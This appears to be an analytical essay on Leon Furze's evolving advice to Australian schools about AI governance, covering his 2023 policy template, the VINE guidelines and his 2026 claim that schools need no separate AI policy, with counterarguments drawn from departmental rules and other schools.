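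By September 2026, Clare sounded less keen on exploring AI. After the PISA results, he said in an interview that schools needed a "digital detox", cited New York's plan to ban AI from primary schools and said he would raise the matter with the other education ministers, according to an Australian Department of Education transcript. The Australia Today's *Australian students record worst-ever digital literacy results despite growing AI use* reported that he had also asked the Australian Education Research Organisation to investigate falling digital literacy results, and had said AI would be a major focus for ministers later in the year. He said "the even bigger question" was what AI "is doing and will do to learning".

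## Furze's advice to schools on governing AI

Furze began advising schools on AI rules before there was a national Framework. In February 2023 he published a policy template for schools to adapt. Three years later he was telling principals they did not need an AI policy.

### Templates and registers, 2023

Furze's *Artificial Intelligence Policy in Secondary Schools* covers eleven areas, including data privacy, acceptable use, citation and regular review. He wrote it for schools that had already decided to accept AI.

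Furze drafted the template partly with ChatGPT and published the steps for schools to follow. He took notes on existing policies, wrote up the eleven areas himself and pasted them into ChatGPT, asking for an outline and for sections on purpose, scope and responsibilities. He then had ChatGPT expand the early sections and suggest discussion points for the rest, and checked the result by hand against his own text. He told schools not to use the template unchanged. They needed this warning because ChatGPT can produce the headings and tone of a policy before anyone at the school has decided what to allow.

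In August, Furze's *AI Principles to Practical Strategies* turned the draft Framework into a list of jobs. He wanted each school to make a person or team responsible for AI, get informed consent for all use of it, and let families contest any decision made with it. Schools should also keep a register of tools. Two of his three sample entries were:

| Tool | Purpose | Data storage | Known risks | Approved? |
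|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Text for projects in various subjects | Deleted after 30 days with chat history off, otherwise kept for training | Bias, possible privacy and security problems | Yes |
| Midjourney | Images for art projects | Kept indefinitely, no opt-out | Biased images of gender and race, possible sexual content | No |

A register like this gives teachers a quick answer and records the reasons for it. But Furze's sample doesn't state what standard a tool must meet to be approved. The third entry lists Microsoft's Bing Chat as approved, with a note that Microsoft stored the data and used it for training. In the same post, Furze told schools to look for systems that delete user data after 30 days.

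His next client was VINE, the Victorian ICT Network for Education, a volunteer-led association of school staff. He spent two school terms consulting its members and launched the guidelines in late 2023, as he recounts in *VINE Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Schools*. The guidelines covered teaching, privacy, safety and fairness, and came with a sample academic integrity policy and a list of recommended apps. Furze thought most schools could leave their integrity policies largely alone because "honesty is still honesty", but that assessment would have to change more.

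The AI Assessment Scale, which Furze co-developed, has five levels, from "No AI" to "AI Exploration". Teachers choose a level for each task or stage of a task so that students know what AI use is allowed. In *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in Australian K-12 Education*, Furze and Roe (2024) drew on a pilot study and examples from other countries to present the scale as a way for schools to put the Framework's principles and guiding statements into practice.

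### "You Don't Need an AI Policy"

In March 2026 Furze told a group of independent primary school heads, several of whom already had an AI policy, that they did not need one. He set out his reasons in a post, *You Don't Need an AI Policy*.

Furze starts from the claim that AI, like the internet, is now part of every system a school uses. Most organisations no longer have an internet policy, because their rules on hiring, marketing and purchasing all take the internet into account. He expects the same to happen with AI.

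A separate policy is also slow to change, because executives, boards and sometimes lawyers have to approve it. Furze thinks one written now would be out of date in three to six months. Policies from 2023 about "chatbots like ChatGPT" did not account for coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can work directly on a computer's files and carry much higher risks.

Yet he thinks a school's existing policies probably cover those risks. Schools have rules for data breaches and cyberbullying, and most already forbid staff to put personal information into unsecured platforms. He therefore tells schools to audit their policies, add "a dot point or two" where AI changes something, and write light guidelines that refer to those policies.

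The internet analogy fits the way AI reaches schools well. AI is now built into Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Canva, so a rule about "AI tools" no longer covers a separate group of products. Education departments have the same problem. In *Artificial intelligence in education*, the NSW Department of Education commits to disabling AI add-ins where it can until it has reviewed them.

The analogy is weaker as an argument against writing a policy. Furze collected rules from the 1990s that now look absurd. In 1998, for example, the US patent office required applicants to send a letter by post before it would email them. The office's reason was that email was not encrypted, which was sound at the time, and a rule can be useful for some years and then be dropped. Schools also never fully abandoned their internet policies. Their digital user agreements and cybersafety policies serve much the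 same purpose under newer names, and Furze lists both among the documents to audit.

Furze's claim about how fast a policy dates is also incomplete. If a privacy policy written before ChatGPT can cover Claude Code, a general AI policy could too, as long as it did not depend on named products. Lists of tools date quickly, but a school can keep them in a separate register.

Existing policies also go out of date. *Future Proofing Schools* (Marcus-Quinn and McCoy, 2025) examined the acceptable use policies of 51 large secondary schools in Ireland. Very few were current for 2024/25, and many dated from before 2020. Furze lists ten kinds of policy to audit, so a school that adds a dot point to each may need ten approvals instead of one.

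The audit is still the sounder part of Furze's advice. Even a school with a separate AI policy has to make sure its privacy and purchasing policies agree with it. LGfL, a British charity that helps schools with technology, recommends both having a separate AI policy and checking existing policies against it.

In August 2023, Furze told schools to keep generative AI out of classrooms and assessment until they had written "clear school policies and guidelines". His 2026 advice partly reverses this. He no longer recommends a separate AI document or says that rules must come first, a condition that had little effect by 2026 because staff and students were using AI anyway. He now says that schools often wrote their AI policies "reactively in 2023", but does not mention that he published a template for one that February. His advice on existing policies dates back to that template, which he placed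 within a wider discussion about "updating your existing cyber/digital policies".

Some of the change is only in the name. On the home page of its 2026 guidelines, VINE tells schools, "These guidelines are your school's AI policy." In *Three years on*, Furze (2026) called them a "living" AI policy. The practical difference is that a school can revise guidelines without going back to its board.

### The case for a formal policy

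Light guidelines can leave students with a different AI rule in each classroom. In the Education Week opinion piece *Is Your School's Approach to AI Too Flexible?*, Arnett (2026) describes a student whose English teacher never mentions AI, whose maths teacher guides the class through using it, and whose social studies teacher bans it but has apparently used it to write the test. Arnett argues that students and staff see guidelines as "flexible or temporary", and proposes a firm default that bans AI on every assignment unless the teacher expressly allows it. Teachers can then add guidelines for particular tasks.

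Arnett cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 86 percent of students said they had used AI in the past school year, but only 22 percent had received guidance on their school's AI policy. These figures mostly show poor communication, since even an excellent board policy would leave students just as confused if nobody explained it. The default rule is a better argument, because with it students know what a teacher's silence means.

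Some Victorian schools have chosen formal policies. Strathcona, an independent girls' school in Melbourne, wanted "shared language, consistency and confidence", according to its deputy principal, Baxter, in *School leadership*. Its policy is already in its second version, which shows that formal policies can be revised.

The board of Victoria University Secondary College, another Victorian school, ratified the college's *Generative AI Policy* (2026) in February and set the next update for February 2029. By Furze's estimate, the policy would go out of date at least six times before then. The college can revise it sooner, and may well need to change its preferred tool, Microsoft Copilot. The rules on citing AI and keeping personal information out of prompts should last longer.

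Joel Sohn, deputy head of Head-Royce, an independent school in California, told the podcast Margin of Thought that the school had started from Furze's framework and worked towards a statement of philosophy instead of a detailed rulebook. Sohn compared detailed AI rules to dress codes, which lead adults to see the violation and not the student.

The legal case for a separate policy is harder to judge. When a reader asked Furze about it, he replied that some voluntary standards recommend a single AI policy but "nothing is enforcing it". That answers whether a school must have one, but a school that penalises a student for using AI will still find the decision easier to defend if it can point to a binding rule. The rule could be in its academic integrity policy, as Furze proposes, but light guidelines alone might not be enough.

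Government schools have less choice. The Victorian Department of Education (2024) has a binding policy on generative AI. Staff may not use AI to write student reports or to communicate directly with parents, and they may not use tools the department has blocked when doing any work, even at home. These rules apply even if a Victorian government school has no AI policy of its own. Furze was speaking to independent schools, which the department's rules don't cover.

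The Victorian Department of Education has recently done some of what Furze recommends. Its log of policy changes, *Recently updated PAL topics*, shows that in October 2026 the department extended its existing mobile phone policy to cover smart glasses. But it also created a new topic on covert filming devices and told every school to have a local policy on student devices by the start of Term 1, 2027.

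### The 2026 VINE guidelines

VINE wanted a new edition of its generative AI guidelines for a launch on 31 March 2026. Furze (2026) writes in *VINE GenAI Guidelines for Schools 2026* that he surveyed member schools in February, hearing mainly from ICT managers, and interviewed leaders in digital learning, ICT and AI teaching. He had a first draft out by early February and revised it five times by March, using the survey, the interviews and comments from a VINE subcommittee. VINE planned the launch for more than 50 leaders from independent schools. Heinrich (2026) records in *The AI GIG* that they met at St Michael's Grammar School and gave feedback on printed copies.

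Furze drew five themes from the consultation:

- School policy and classroom practice had moved far apart since 2023.
- Staff were using AI tools without approval, mainly because the official route was too slow.
- Schools worried less about cheating and more about cognitive offloading, in which a student hands a tool the thinking that the student was meant to do.
- Teachers had split into power users, "blockers" and "confident amateurs", who used AI eagerly without understanding it.
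- Students had become anxious, and some in Year 10 were asking whether a career in graphic design had any point.

These themes come mostly from people who run school technology. Furze doesn't say how many survey responses or interviews he collected, and he quotes no classroom teachers, students or parents. Every school he consulted was concerned about unapproved tools, but ICT managers are the staff most likely to have that concern. The sample probably distorts the picture of teachers most. His interviewees saw a return to exam-style assessment as a sign that a teacher was a "blocker", yet New South Wales has since pushed its senior schools in that direction. The first draft already had the new three-part structure, so the survey probably did little to shape it.

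The three parts, or pillars, are Teaching and Learning, Ethics and Wellbeing, and Privacy and Security. VINE gives the example of a teacher who picks an AI marking app, which is a teaching, ethical and privacy decision at once. Each pillar has short position statements and tools that a school can adapt. One tool, the deepfake protocol in VINE's *Practical Toolkit*, fills a gap Furze had found in the Framework. Under the protocol, staff should not view or save the content, should go straight to the police if it is sexual and involves a minor, and should meet the affected student within 24 hours.

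VINE's *Teaching & Learning* addresses cognitive offloading by separating AI use that supports a student's learning from use that bypasses it. Furze had raised the problem in August 2023, and he now had classroom material on it. One prompt in the toolkit has students consider whether asking AI to summarise a chapter they have read is the same as asking it to summarise one they haven't. This is a good way to start a discussion, but a teacher can't use it to tell whether a particular student did the thinking, which is partly why VINE requires students to do "No AI" tasks in class under supervision.

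The guidelines also adopt the AI Assessment Scale, which *How I use the AI Assessment Scale* (Furze, 2025) describes as mainly a tool for designing assessments. Within two months of the launch, Furze was questioning whether scales were still adequate. In *Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026), he agreed with Jason Lodge's criticism that people's use of AI is too tangled to fit a scale's categories, though he thought most teachers and students did not yet use AI that way. He wrote that every framework, including his own, had been "useful for a time and insufficient for what came next".

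VINE's *Privacy & Security* sorts AI use into three risk zones:

| Zone | Typical use | What the school requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Personal productivity | Staff draft, brainstorm or organise notes, with no student data | Openness about use, but no formal approval |
| 2. Classroom-facing | AI helps with teaching, or its output reaches students | An approved or fast-tracked tool, and staff training |
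| 3. Student data | AI processes student work, learning analytics or reports | Formal approval, a privacy impact assessment, and sign-off from IT and leadership |

The zone depends on the data and on who receives the output, so the model should go out of date more slowly than a list of apps. Zone 3 is narrower than it looks, because VINE bars identifying information from every AI tool. Furze (2026), in *Shadow AI*, confirmed that the zone covers only "non-identifying student data". A student's report is hard to anonymise while keeping it useful.

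VINE aims for "zero covert AI tool use", not zero unapproved use. Furze uses "shadow AI" for tools that staff try without checking, often with good intentions. Use is covert when staff know they shouldn't be using a tool and hide it. He argues that punishing well-meaning staff teaches them to hide what they use. VINE therefore wants schools to thank staff who come forward, then permit the tool, permit it with conditions, pause it for up to four weeks or stop it. Schools should also make approved tools easier to get than unapproved ones.

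This is a sensible response to a teacher who tried an app because the official one was slow. Furze supports it with stories from schools but gives no evidence that people disclose more when schools stop punishing them. He calls covert use "a culture problem" and says little about what to do when someone keeps hiding a tool after being offered an easy way to disclose it.

### Five weeks of unnoticed transcription

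At one school in the consultation, a staff member had used an AI transcription tool in meetings for five weeks without anyone knowing. The school had nothing in writing that covered this. A director of learning technologies asked whether the time saved was worth the effect on "the psychological safety in the room".

A policy based on Furze's February 2023 template would have helped a little. He had suggested that schools keep a register of AI technologies and train staff not to put personal data in prompts, so the principal could have objected that the tool was unlisted and that people's details had gone into it. But Furze was thinking of chatbots and image generators, and the template doesn't cover recording people. His August call for informed consent to all AI use comes closer to covering it, though he was writing mainly about students and parents.

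An audit of existing policies would probably have caught the problem with the supplier. Furze's March 2026 list includes software procurement and data storage, and either should have led someone to ask where the recordings went. The missing consent would have been easier to overlook, because the nearest item on the list, "cybersafety and digital consent", does not mention meetings. VINE's audit checklist is more specific and includes a question on whether the staff code of conduct covers meeting recording.

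Statement 3.9 of VINE's 2026 guidelines covers this case. Nobody may use AI to record, transcribe or summarise a meeting unless every participant has consented at or before the start of that meeting. Consent for one meeting does not carry over to the next. The school would then document which tool the staff member had used and what data had gone into it, and would probably pause use of the tool while someone checked the supplier.

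Read strictly, VINE's ban on identifying information would rule out most of the transcripts that statement 3.9 allows, because a recording of a student support meeting is full of such information. Victoria's information commissioner avoids part of this problem by focusing on the tool. According to iTnews' *OVIC sets limits on GenAI tool use in external meetings*, outsiders who meet the commissioner's staff must disclose any AI note-taker at the start and may not use publicly available ones.

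A Victorian government school would have had a clear answer without the VINE guidelines. The Victorian Department of Education tells schools to direct staff not to upload audio of students, staff or parents to generative AI tools, and it makes no exception for consent. A government school that copied VINE's rule would be allowing something its department forbids. The department's rule, which is part of a separate, formal AI policy, was about twenty months old when Furze ran his consultation, yet it still covered the case. That is hard to reconcile with his view that an AI policy becomes outdated in three to six months.
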